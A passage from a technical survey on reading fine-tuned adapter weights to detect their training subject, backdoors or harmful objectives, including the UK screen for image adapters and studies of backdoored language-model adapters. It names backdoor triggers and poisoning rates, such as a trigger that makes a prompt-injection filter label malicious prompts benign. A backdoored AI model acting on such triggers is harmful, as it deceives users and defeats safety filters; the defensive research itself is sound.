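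Some of these designs accept adapters of any rank, which is useful for a hub. Putterman and colleagues trained metanetworks on rank-4 face adapters and tested them on ranks from 1 to 32. GL-net and the multiplied-out design mostly kept their accuracy, except at rank 1, but the singular-value design got noticeably worse. GL-net needed at most seconds per adapter, even for a 175-billion-weight base model, assuming one adapted matrix in each layer.

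### The canonical form

*W2T* removes the ambiguity before any learning begins by converting all factorisations of an update into one standard list of components, which an ordinary transformer can process. The conversion takes three steps.

1. Split each factor into perpendicular directions of length 1 and a small r × r matrix that holds everything else. This is the QR decomposition, and it gives B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A.
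2. Multiply the two small matrices to get the core, M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is also r × r. The whole update is then ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
3. Find the singular value decomposition of the core, M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ, and carry its directions back to full size with U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂.

The result, ΔW = UΣVᵀ, is an exact singular value decomposition of the full update, computed without forming the full matrix. In the example, Q_B is (1, 2)/√5, R_B is √5, Q_A is (0.6, 0.8) and R_A is 5. The core is the single number 5√5 ≈ 11.18, so the canonical form has strength 11.18, output direction (0.45, 0.89) and input direction (0.6, 0.8). Doubling B and halving A changes R_B to 2√5 and R_A to 2.5 but nothing else. Negating B reverses one of the two directions relative to the other, so the canonical form preserves the sign information missing from the singular value.

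For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, these steps take on the order of 2 million operations, while multiplying out the update alone takes 268 million. In *W2T*'s timing test, they took 0.78 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for the direct method.

The canonical form is still not fully unique. Reversing both directions of a component gives the same component, so the software needs a fixed rule for choosing signs. If two singular values are exactly equal, any rotation of their directions within the same plane is equally valid. Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause problems in practice because a tiny change in the update can rotate the directions a long way.

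After the conversion, *W2T* turns each component into a token, a short vector that a transformer can process. Two small networks encode the input and output directions, and the singular value controls how strongly the result counts. A first transformer compares the components within each matrix and combines them, giving more weight to the stronger ones. A second transformer compares the matrices, using labels for each one's layer and type, and produces a single vector for the whole adapter, which the classifier takes as input.

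### Where the canonical form helped and where it didn't

*W2T* tested this on much larger populations of adapters than Putterman and colleagues had. The image adapters were for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the language adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the AUROC for predicting attributes of the training data. The last column gives the best result from three networks that take raw factors as input.

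| Training data for each adapter | Adapters | *W2T* | GL-net | Best raw design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 photographs of one celebrity (40 attributes) | 10,177 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| One photograph of a bird (312 attributes) | 11,788 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| One short text (28 emotion categories) | 20,000 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

On face adapters, both methods that handled the ambiguity did far better than those that did not, and they performed almost equally well. When *W2T* replaced its canonical form with raw factors and kept the rest of the network, performance fell nearly to the level of the other raw designs, so the benefit came mainly from the conversion. Without retraining, the network also worked on face adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the original base model. It reached an AUROC of 0.89, as good as that of a network trained on adapters for version 1.5.

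The emotion result was weak, at 0.61. Each of those adapters was trained on a single text, for at most four passes and often at a low learning rate, so the weights may have contained little signal. Training on thousands of agent sessions would presumably leave a stronger one. Still, the emotion adapters were the only one of the three populations trained on text, and the good result on faces doesn't show that a similar network could recognise something as abstract as agency in a language adapter.

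*W2T*'s most striking result comes from a fourth population, 10,000 adapters trained on the easier ARC questions. Its predictions of their accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values and were off by 0.3 percentage points on average. But the adapters all had the same base model, rank and training questions. They differed in training settings, including a learning rate that varied sixtyfold, and the three raw designs already reached correlations of 0.72 to 0.92. As with the science questions in *Learning on LoRAs*, much of this performance could come from recognising how strongly each adapter was trained. Predicting accuracy from the training settings alone, as Unterthiner and colleagues did, would help test this.

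A retrieval test gives a better idea of how far this knowledge carries over. *W2T* froze the network it had trained to predict accuracy on the easy ARC questions and used it to search 1,296 adapters from four other tasks. Given an adapter trained on one task, the network had to rank others from the same task near the top. A score of 100 means that the first ten all came from that task.

| Task | *W2T* | GL-net | Similarity of raw weights |
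|---|---|---|---|
| Harder ARC questions | 99 | 78 | 40 |
| Python programming | 88 | 81 | 24 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 51 | 0 | 45 |
| School mathematics | 25 | 17 | 33 |

The network was almost perfect on the task most like its training task and surprisingly good on programming. On school mathematics it scored about 25, which is no better than chance because about a quarter of the adapters in the pool came from that task. A representation that predicts accuracy on one test can evidently group adapters from some unfamiliar tasks and fail completely on others. Agent tasks would be unfamiliar to all of these networks, since none of the populations contains agents.

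### When raw weights are good enough

In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) skipped the conversion. They cut the raw entries of B and A into tokens of 320 numbers and trained an autoencoder on them, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from it. This training needs no labels, which would be useful for agency because those labels are so hard to get. Their data was 8,192 adapters for an image model, with each adapter trained to draw one synthetic face.

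Their codes tolerated noise better than the raw weights did. When they added random noise to the raw weights, at three-quarters of the weights' natural spread, most faces turned into texture. The same relative amount of noise in the codes left people recognisable. They also used a simple method to find a direction in the codes that made a person bald, but it worked about as well on the raw weights.

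This is compatible with the poor results for raw weights elsewhere. Every adapter in the main population was rank 1, which leaves only a nonzero scaling factor free in each matrix, so no mixing can occur. The adapters also shared a base model and a training recipe, which probably kept that factor fairly consistent. Adapters on a hub vary in rank, base model and training recipe.

Grävinghoff and colleagues trained one autoencoder on adapters of ranks 1 and 2. They sized every matrix for rank 2 and padded the unused half for rank-1 adapters. Faces generated with the reconstructed rank-1 adapters were about 32% further from the originals than when the autoencoder was trained on rank 1 alone. Padding for a hub's full range of ranks would presumably make reconstruction worse still.

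They also point out a flaw in their data. The full collection has 64,974 adapters but only 9,256 different faces, and they split it by adapter, so near-copies of one person's adapter could appear in both the training and test sets. This makes the test scores on facial attributes too high. A population of agent adapters could easily have the same problem if many of them came from the same recorded sessions.

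### Fully fine-tuned models have a different ambiguity

A publisher can also fine-tune every weight and upload a complete model. Such a model has no B and A to refactor, but people can reorder its neurons. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the file but not the output. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders.

An adapter generally doesn't have this freedom. Its base model stays fixed, so reordering the rows of ΔW would apply each change to the wrong neuron. This is one reason adapters for one base model are easier to compare than separately trained networks.

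Graph metanetworks deal with the reordering by turning the network into a graph, with a node for every neuron and an edge for every weight. The metanetwork repeatedly updates each node using its neighbours and the weights on the connecting edges. The nodes of a graph have no order, so the order of the neurons in the file makes no difference. The drawback is that the memory and computation needed grow with the number of weights. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, found that more than one round of updates on an image model with 21 million weights didn't fit into the 64 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

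The metanetwork does a little processing at the level of neurons, then merges each part of the network being analyzed into one node, so that further processing takes almost no computation. Merging uses averages, maxima and other quantities that don't depend on order. For a transformer, the metanetwork first combines the neurons within each attention head, one of several parallel units that relate different parts of the input, and then combines the heads into layers. In the 21-million-weight model, this reduced the graph from 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges to 208 nodes and 363 edges at the level of heads, and to 88 nodes and 123 edges at the level of layers.

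Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used this to predict the accuracy of 3,640 such models. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 an unrelated one, the best hierarchical version scored 0.94 and an ordinary graph metanetwork 0.80. Simple layer statistics of the kind that Unterthiner and colleagues used beat the ordinary graph metanetwork with much less computation, scoring 0.88. The statistics also detected backdoors in a smaller type of image network, with an AUROC of at least 0.986 for each of three attacks. That was close to the best hierarchical version, while the ordinary graph metanetwork was near chance on two of the three. A more elaborate detector for agency should probably have to beat such statistics before anyone adopts it.

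The largest networks in these experiments had 86 million weights, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that models with billions of weights remain difficult. For a fully fine-tuned language model, it is simpler to subtract the base model's weights and decompose the difference, as *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* does. This works only if the base model is known and the publisher has left the neurons in their original order.

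## A complete example: the UK AI Security Institute's screen for image adapters

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues published a detector for image adapters. Building it involved most of the steps that an agency detector would need, from choosing labels to testing on unfamiliar adapters. They eventually want to detect adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. A new UK offence will cover adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for that purpose, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Africa and colleagues therefore worked without any examples of such adapters. In February, *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) had proposed inspecting a model's parameters for the same purpose, but left controlled experiments to future work.

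### What the descriptions reveal

They first collected the descriptions and file headers of 63,288 image adapters from a large hub. How much a file reveals depends mostly on the program that made it. One program, which made 21% of the adapters, records the learning rate, details of the training images and how often each trigger word appeared. Another, which made 45%, records only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The remaining files vary in how much they reveal.

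Africa and colleagues searched the 13,224 detailed records for signs of backdoors. About 12% of the adapters used a rare trigger word, which is also an ordinary way to name a new subject. Only 22 combined a rare trigger with regularisation, which here means extra training on ordinary images so that the model behaves normally without the trigger. This doesn't show that backdoors are rare, because someone hiding one can choose a program that records less, or edit the record.

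### Harmless stand-ins

Africa and colleagues could not use the real label, so they used a harmless stand-in, the apparent age of the people an adapter draws. They trained adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and tested whether a classifier could tell from the weights which age group an adapter was trained on. A hub could then train its detector on lawful adapters and apply it to uploads.

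Age is only part of what the screen needs to detect. An adapter for drawing storybook children could score as high as a harmful one, so a hub would also need a signal for sexual content. Africa and colleagues did not test whether the age signal remains detectable in an adapter that combines the two.

Their main population has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Each adapter learned one concept, which was faces of one age group for 300 adapters, a genus of living things for another 300, and a kind of bird, scene, object, texture or land cover for the other 357. For each adapter, they randomly chose a rank of 8, 16 or 32, one of three learning rates spanning a fourfold range, and one of two optimisers (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). They also varied the captions.

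The detector reads 16 matrices in the model's cross-attention blocks, which feed information from the prompt into the unfinished picture. For each matrix, it computes the singular value decomposition of ΔW with the same QR shortcut as *W2T*. It keeps only the output direction of the strongest component and discards the rest, including all the singular values. Joining the 16 directions gives a list of 12,480 numbers.

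The classifier is logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the totals into a probability for each category. It trains on four-fifths of the adapters and is tested on the remaining fifth, and this repeats until every adapter has been tested once. None of this needs a graphics processor.

### Why the output direction should carry the subject

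The strongest output direction of the idealised update γwaᵀ is w, the direction in which the adapter shifts the output when its cue is present. Africa and colleagues also argue that training should produce an update close to this form.

Each training step changes a matrix by an amount proportional to g xᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g describes how the layer's output should change to reduce the error. If every training picture shows the same subject, the g vectors should have a shared part w, so that g = λw + ξ, where λ is a number and ξ is whatever is peculiar to that step. Adding up all the steps gives

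ΔW = −ηwaᵀ + E,

where η is the step size, a is the sum of the inputs weighted by λ, and E collects the peculiar parts. The inputs differ from step to step and blend into a, but w is the same throughout. If E is small enough, the strongest output direction is close to w.

LoRA distorts the input side further. B starts at zero and A at random values A₀, so the first step changes only B, and the update becomes −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ. The output side is still w, but the input side depends on the random start. For example, suppose w = (1, 2) and a = (3, 4), and we train two rank-1 adapters, starting from A₀ = (1, 0) and A₀ = (0, 1). Leaving out −η, the first adapter's update has rows (3, 0) and (6, 0), and the second's has rows (0, 4) and (0, 8). The updates share an output direction but have perpendicular input directions, even though both adapters were trained on the same example.

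This derivation covers only the first step, but the experimental results are consistent with it. On the seven categories, the strongest output direction gave an AUROC of 0.979 and the strongest input direction gave 0.822. Using both gave 0.977, so adding the input direction did not improve the result.

How far E can turn the output direction depends on the gap between the two largest singular values. Suppose these are 3 and 1, a gap of 2, and E has strength 0.5. By Wedin's theorem, the sine of the angle between the old and new directions is at most 0.5/(2 − 0.5) = 1/3, so the angle is at most about 19 degrees. With a gap of 0.1, the theorem would give no useful limit for the same E.

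### What the detector recovered

Africa and colleagues compute an AUROC for each of the seven categories against the other six and average the results, so guessing still gives 0.5. The average was 0.976.

| Category | Adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 10 | 1.000 |
| Apparent age (all three groups together) | 300 | 0.998 |
| Objects | 100 | 0.989 |
| Genera | 300 | 0.984 |
| Scenes | 100 | 0.963 |
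| Textures | 47 | 0.951 |
| Birds | 100 | 0.945 |

Naming the right category is harder than ranking. The classifier's top guess was right 76% of the time, averaged over categories. When it was wrong, it usually mistook one kind of natural image for another.

The age row only shows that the detector can tell face adapters from the rest. Separating children, youths and adults from one another is a better test, because all those pictures came from the same collection, so the detector couldn't succeed by recognising the collection. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 0.993 on this test.

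When Africa and colleagues shuffled the labels, the seven-category AUROC fell to 0.50, and random numbers in place of the weights gave 0.51. They also tried to predict the training settings from the same output directions, and got 0.51 for rank, 0.55 for learning rate and 0.43 for optimiser, all close to guessing. They conclude that the feature reflects what an adapter learned rather than how it was trained. This is good evidence within their population, but learning rates varied much less there than in the populations used by *W2T* and by Putterman and colleagues. Discarding the singular values also removes the most obvious trace of a high learning rate, a larger update.

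The image collection is harder to rule out, because each of the seven categories came from its own collection, except birds, which appeared in two. A bird detector trained and tested on both collections scored 0.957. When it was trained on birds from one collection and tested on birds from the other, it scored 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. The detector had evidently learned something about birds, but some of the 0.957 came from recognising the collection.

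The singular values support the same conclusion. A classifier using the eight largest from each matrix, 128 numbers in all, reached 0.959 without any information about direction. One using only the overall size of each update, 16 numbers in all, reached 0.850. These results show that magnitude also carries a lot of information, although Africa and colleagues say that direction, not magnitude, identifies the subject. The random settings can't explain these results. Perhaps some collections require larger changes to the base model than others, which would let a classifier identify the collection from the size of the changes. Repeating the comparison on the age adapters alone would help settle this.

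### Unrelated, mixed and hidden subjects

Most uploads to a hub have nothing to do with a detector's target, so Africa and colleagues ran the three-way age detector on 627 adapters for other content. The highest of the three probabilities averaged 0.367, compared with 0.333 if all age groups were rated equally likely. On 100 adapters of people without age labels, the average was 0.40. No adapter in either set exceeded 0.7, their threshold for a confident answer.

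Zero errors in 627 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5%. The rate on a hub could be higher, because uploads there vary more than these 627 did.

Africa and colleagues also tried methods that need no labels and flag whatever looks unusual. These methods scored 0.96 at flagging textures and 0.92 at flagging scenes as new when the reference set lacked them, but only 0.49 on age. An agency detector probably can't avoid labels this way, since there is no particular reason to expect agent adapters to look unusual.

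Next they trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, from 10% to 90% child. The detector's training set had contained no mixtures, but its probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The probability passed the midpoint at about 55% child faces, so most adapters trained on a minority of child faces scored below the midpoint. In a separate test, the same output directions distinguished harmless adapters with 5–10% faces in their training data from those with none, at an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

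In the hardest test, 60 backdoored adapters learned to produce an age group only when a trigger was present, and their training data included ordinary images to hide this. Another 60 matched adapters learned the age group without a trigger. The AUROC for age was 1.00 on the adapters without a trigger and 0.83 on the backdoored ones, where it was 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. The chance level for AUROC is 0.5, but Africa and colleagues compare 0.83 with 0.33, which is the accuracy of guessing among three groups.

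They scored each set of 60 separately, so the 0.83 seems to come from a classifier trained on other backdoored adapters with known labels. A hub would more likely have to find hidden subjects with a detector trained on open ones. The features also separated backdoored from open adapters perfectly, but the two sets were trained differently, and the classifier may have detected that difference.

### Noise, rescaling and lower precision

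Africa and colleagues then altered the age adapters and scored them with a detector trained on unaltered ones.

| Change to the weights | AUROC for age |
|---|---|
| None | 0.992 |
| Random noise, half the scale of the weights | 0.989 |
| Random noise, equal to the scale of the weights | 0.985 |
| Random noise, twice the scale of the weights | 0.971 |
| Multiplying by 0.25 or by 4 | 0.992 |
| Making all updates the same size | 0.992 |
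| Storing in 16 bits or 8 bits | 0.992 |
| Storing in 4 bits | 0.990 |

The results for rescaling and equal sizes were certain in advance, since neither changes any direction.

The noise result is more informative, though it is less surprising than it looks because random noise spreads over every direction of a matrix. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the strongest component of noise with the same overall size as ΔW is only about 6% of that size, so the noise barely turns a dominant direction in ΔW. A publisher who wanted to avoid detection would choose the change more carefully, and Africa and colleagues withhold the details of two methods of doing so that worked moderately well.

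### Comparison with running the model

Africa and colleagues compared their detector with the method of Suriyakumar and colleagues, which feeds random noise into the adapted model and classifies its internal activity. They ran it with 1,024 noise samples and 30 steps per sample, for a total of 30,720 passes through the network per adapter.

Reading the weights did better on age (0.993 against 0.967) and much better on genera (0.987 against 0.860). On all seven categories, running the model did slightly better, at 0.986 against 0.976. The two methods made different mistakes, and combining them raised the score to between 0.993 and 0.995. The comparison may slightly understate how well running the model can work, because Africa and colleagues recorded activity at one place in the network, while Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results by combining activity from several places.

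Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested their method on real target adapters, which the UK study did not do. Authorised bodies held these adapters throughout. The method caught all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for its larger successor SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev, a newer image model. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the first two base models and about 4% for FLUX.1-dev, where security and computing constraints limited them to four noise samples per adapter. Catching 18 out of 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 85%.

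On the same adapters, classifiers using raw weights scored between 0.68 and 0.87. They read randomly compressed weights rather than leading output directions, so their scores don't show how well the UK detector would have done. The new Act lets the government permit organisations to possess such generators for testing, which might eventually allow a direct comparison.

### Rules for building an adapter population

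Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, used far more adapters than the UK study, with much less variety among them. They trained 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 264 concepts, such as breeds of dog, in ten broad classes. Each adapter had rank 1 and was trained on 4 to 15 pictures for 200 steps, all at the same learning rate. Training took 2,096 hours of GPU time, or about 75 seconds per adapter.

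They then predicted each adapter's broad class from its weights. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The compressed version in the table keeps 200 numbers per adapter, or 1,000 for the largest set.

| Adapters | Accuracy from all raw entries | Accuracy from compressed entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 81% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 78% |

They didn't classify the full 100,000, because each adapter's list had almost 100,000 numbers and the computation became too expensive.

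More adapters helped a great deal, but a good feature can reduce the number needed. With 70 training adapters per class, the best AUROC in Duszenko and Bielak's main comparison was 0.86. The UK feature reached about 0.87 with three adapters per category and 0.97 with 80, although the categories were different and perhaps easier. Needing fewer adapters matters for agency because measuring an adapter's capability gain can easily cost more than training it.

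Captions can reveal the label. Duszenko and Bielak's captions all had the form "a photo of sks" followed by the broad class, which their classifier had to predict. On the 1,000-adapter set, a single cross-attention matrix gave 97% accuracy, while most matrices that don't read the prompt were near chance. The classifier may have been detecting the word "dog" in the captions rather than dogs in the pictures. Africa and colleagues checked for this by training adapters with randomised captions, and subject recovery was 1.00, compared with 0.99 for real captions. Records of agent sessions pose the same problem if they all begin with the same instructions or use the same command format. A population of adapters should therefore include harmless ones trained on that format too.

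Training settings need to vary independently of the label. Duszenko and Bielak kept the settings fixed, which prevents a classifier from exploiting them but leaves untested how well it would work on the varied adapters in a hub. In adapters collected from a hub, the settings often correlate with the label. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that adapters for adult content on CivitAI had a median rank of 64, against 32 for other adapters, and twice the median learning rate. A classifier given only the size of each layer's update did about as well as one given compressed weights. Agent adapters probably also differ from ordinary chat adapters in rank and length of training, so a useful population needs some harmless adapters with long training and some agents with short training.

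The adapters in each class should be trained on data from several sources, with whole sources held back for testing. Suriyakumar and colleagues used six collections of ordinary images and three of adult images, and left out one of each during training. They also trained classifiers to tell apart adapters from two collections of the same class, which should fail if the features reflect only content. Classifiers using compressed weights succeeded on two of the three base models, while those using the method that runs the model stayed near chance on the same two. The equivalent for agents is to hold back whole environments, so that a detector trained on web-browsing and coding adapters has to recognise an adapter trained to manage a calendar.

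Researchers should also choose the feature before looking at the test results. Duszenko and Bielak reported 98% accuracy at recognising adapters trained on explicit drawings, but they had only 160 adapters, tested on a fifth of them, and picked the best-performing layer during evaluation. They also reported a result that is hard to believe. On the 50,000-adapter set, five summary statistics computed over all of an adapter's weights together gave 93% accuracy, while the same statistics computed for each matrix separately gave 64%, even though the per-matrix statistics contain nearly all the information in the overall ones. Controls such as shuffled labels, which the UK study used, might help find the cause.

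### From picture subjects to agency

Each UK detector works for only one base model, but the method transfers to others. Africa and colleagues trained separate detectors for SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, which scored 0.997 and 1.000 on the seven categories. Most of the harder tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is the base model for only 4% of the surveyed adapters, while FLUX models account for 69%. About a third of the surveyed adapters have ranks other than the 8, 16 and 32 used in training. A fifth change no attention matrices, so a detector that reads only those matrices couldn't screen them.

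Each adapter also contained a single concept, which favours a method that keeps only the strongest direction. If an adapter contains two unrelated concepts with strengths 5 and 3, and their input and output directions are perpendicular, the strongest direction belongs entirely to the first. Keeping three directions would recover the second, but in an adapter with many concepts, a weak one could still fall outside the top three.

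Researchers have no legal need for a stand-in for agency, but they may want one to save money. For example, they could label each adapter by whether its training data contained action sequences. They could check such a label with a test modeled on the experiment with mixed faces. They would train a detector on the label, measure the capability gain of a smaller set of adapters, and see whether the detector's score rises with the gain.

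Agency may not have a single direction like the one for a picture's subject. The argument for that direction assumes that all the training examples push a layer's output the same way, which is plausible for 20 pictures of one face. In recorded agent sessions, the right continuation might be a search query, a correction to a file or a decision to stop. These may share little more than the command format. If so, the strongest direction would identify an adapter like Syntax, which only fixes the format, as readily as one that made the model better at choosing actions. *Watch the Weights* (2025) already interprets the top singular vectors of weight differences in fine-tuned language models, so extracting the direction is feasible, but it is still unclear whether the direction tracks capability gain.

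## Testing whether a detector still works on other models and training methods

Three studies from 2026 tested detectors that read only the weights of language model adapters. Two looked for backdoors and the third for harmful training objectives, so none measured agency. All three reported perfect scores when the training recipe stayed the same, although one scored its detector on the same adapters it had used to choose the feature and the threshold. Two of the studies then changed the base model, the rank or the training method, and their detectors did much worse.

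### Perfect scores on three model families

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built backdoor detectors for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The adapters have rank 16, and the detectors read four attention matrices in the 21st layer only. The query and key matrices determine which earlier text the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from that text.

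The detector computes five statistics for each matrix. Four come from the singular values: the largest one, its share of the total, the Frobenius norm and the entropy. The fifth is kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of ΔW are much larger than the rest. Logistic regression then turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score.

Each of the three base models had 400 harmless adapters, 50 trained on each of eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, coding and classification. Each also had 100 backdoored adapters, half responding to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:", with 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples poisoned. These 500 adapters were used to fit the classifier and choose its threshold. For each base model, the detector then classified another 50 harmless and 50 backdoored adapters without error.

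The test adapters were new, but they differed from the earlier ones in little more than the random seed. The harmless ones were trained on four of the eight datasets used earlier, and the backdoored ones had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates. The result therefore doesn't show whether a detector would catch a third trigger. It also doesn't show that one detector works on all three families, because each family had its own detector.

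Some of their other measurements suggest that one detector for all model families would struggle. The most informative statistic was the largest singular value's share on Qwen, kurtosis on Llama and entropy on Gemma. A high value can indicate a backdoor in one model and a harmless adapter in another, so they had to score each statistic in whichever direction worked. Across 2,104 adapters, the average statistics depended more on the base model than on the backdoor. Adapters for the same family had an average cosine similarity of 0.32, against −0.15 for different families. They conclude that a detector for a new family needs labeled adapters from that family.

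There is some evidence that the weights also reveal the backdoor's content. For Llama, the strongest output direction of the output matrix was translated into a ranked list of 20 tokens, which was then searched for pieces of "HACKED", the word the backdoor produces. The first piece appeared at position 4.75 on average at 5% poisoning and 20.35 at 1%, where 21 means that no piece was in the list. Since the detector made no errors at any poisoning rate, it presumably used something else to catch the 1% adapters.

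### The spread of update sizes

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained adapters to filter out prompt injections, texts that try to override a model's instructions. In the backdoored versions, the filter classifies a malicious prompt as benign if "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" comes before it. On the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 normal ones made the trigger work every time. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

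Each of these adapters changes 196 matrices. Lelle computes the typical size of an entry in each update (the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries) and takes the standard deviation of the 196 results, which is high if an adapter changes some matrices much more than others. It ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for four clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for 30 backdoored ones. The AUROC is 1.00, but the gap between the groups is only about 1%, and Lelle picked this feature from 19 candidates by their scores on the same 34 adapters.

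The two backdoor studies found different signs of a backdoor in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the update was the weakest of their five statistics, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, while the largest singular value's share scored 0.75 to 0.83. In Lelle's study, measures of size worked best, and several measures of concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64. Both studies used rank-16 adapters for small models, but one backdoor prints a fixed word and the other reverses a classification. Backdoors may have no general signature, and the signs may instead depend on the particular backdoor and training recipe.

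### The same feature on a larger model

Lelle repeated the experiment on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, with four clean and 19 backdoored adapters. The backdoors worked at least as well as before, but the AUROC of the same feature fell to 0.65. The best of the 19 features reached 0.70. With the threshold set just high enough to flag none of the clean adapters, that feature detected nine of the 19 backdoored ones.

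The random seed explains most of the failure. This table gives the feature's range for each seed Lelle used for both clean and backdoored adapters.

| Seed | Range across all poisoning levels, including none (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73–6.00 |
| 2 | 6.14–6.38 |
| 42 | 6.23–6.42 |

Every adapter with seed 1 scored below every adapter with seed 2, whether or not it had a backdoor. The backdoor shifted the average by 4.2 standard deviations of the clean adapters on the smaller model and only 0.26 on the larger one. Lelle attributes the variation to the random starting values of the weights. But the seed also determined the order of the training data and which examples were poisoned, so the cause is uncertain.

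The evidence is mixed on whether weights get harder to read as models grow. After a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that weight analysis works best on small models for which clean reference models are available, and much less well on large ones. But the UK detectors for image adapters did no worse on larger base models. Lelle tested one model of this size and only single-number features, so a classifier that combines many features might do better.

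On a model from a different family, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, the original feature scored 0.56, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. Three of those four measure the average size of the updates rather than their spread. The perfect separation is weak evidence, because a meaningless feature would separate two groups of three perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. With 19 features to try, about two should do so by luck.

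The Llama adapters had also learned a different trigger from the same poisoned examples. The Qwen adapters responded to almost any mention of an RFC (a type of internet standards document), while the Llama adapters responded to the lowercase token "per" at the start of a prompt, so even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" set off the two strongest Llama backdoors 85–90% of the time. Identical training data can therefore produce different behaviour in different base models. This could also happen when adapters are trained on recorded agent sessions, so researchers should measure the capability gain again for each base model rather than copy the label from another.

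### A threshold that fails at other ranks

Lelle next trained three clean and three backdoored adapters for the 1.5-billion-weight model at each of ranks 8 and 32. The threshold from rank 16 was 10.52 in the units below.

| Rank | Clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | Backdoored adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | Flagged at 10.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | none of either |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | all backdoored, no clean |
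| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | all of both |

The feature still separates clean from backdoored adapters perfectly within each rank, with an AUROC of 1.00 at all three, so only the threshold is wrong. If a hub pooled equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters from each of the three ranks, the overall AUROC would drop to 0.67, because every backdoored rank-8 adapter would score below every clean rank-16 one.

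The failure on adapters of other ranks is much easier to fix than the failure on the larger model. The rank is visible in the shapes of B and A, so a hub could train some clean adapters at each common rank and set a separate threshold for each. On the model with seven billion weights, no threshold would help, because the scores of clean and backdoored adapters overlap.

Part of the rank effect may come from how Lelle measured the updates. He seems to have used BA without the constant α/r that scales it in the model. If α stayed at 16, as his description implies, the true updates are twice as large as BA at rank 8 and half as large at rank 32. The old threshold would then flag every rank-8 adapter and no rank-32 adapter, the opposite of the table's results. A hub would need to record whether its detector includes α/r.

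### The detector that runs the model

Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapted model. It places 21 phrases before malicious prompts and records how often each phrase makes the filter answer "benign". The score is the best phrase's success rate minus the average across phrases. For one backdoored adapter, the best phrase worked on 53% of prompts and the average phrase on 9%, a score of 0.44. No clean adapter scored above 0.025.

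With that threshold unchanged, the detector flagged all six backdoored adapters tested on the seven-billion-weight Qwen model and all three on Llama, and it passed the one clean adapter on each. Two clean adapters are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate, but the detector still worked where the weight feature failed. This is probably because a gap of 0.44 means the same thing for any model, a difference in how often the filter gives a wrong answer. A spread of 1.05 ten-thousandths means little without other adapters of the same rank for the same base model.

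The method relies on someone including a phrase that resembles the trigger. Without any RFC phrases, it missed five of the 30 backdoored adapters on the small model, and the weight feature caught all five. Lelle then tried a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When none of the phrases resembled it, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019 to 0.031 and a clean one had 0.029, so the gap could not tell them apart.

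Agency is a better target for this kind of test because an evaluator can choose tasks without guessing a secret phrase, unless the publisher has hidden the agency behind a trigger. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks should also be easier to compare across base models than any statistic of the weights.

### Identifying the training objective

Paul asked whether an adapter's weights show what its training was meant to achieve. All 38 adapters have rank 8 and change the query and value matrices in each of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

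| Intended effect | Adapters | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy baseline | 10 | Supervised training on preferred answers |
| More harmful | 8 | DPO with reversed preferences |
| Less helpful | 6 | DPO with reversed preferences |
| Fewer refusals | 6 | Steering |
| More flattery | 4 | Steering |
| Mixed, from an earlier pilot | 4 | DPO |

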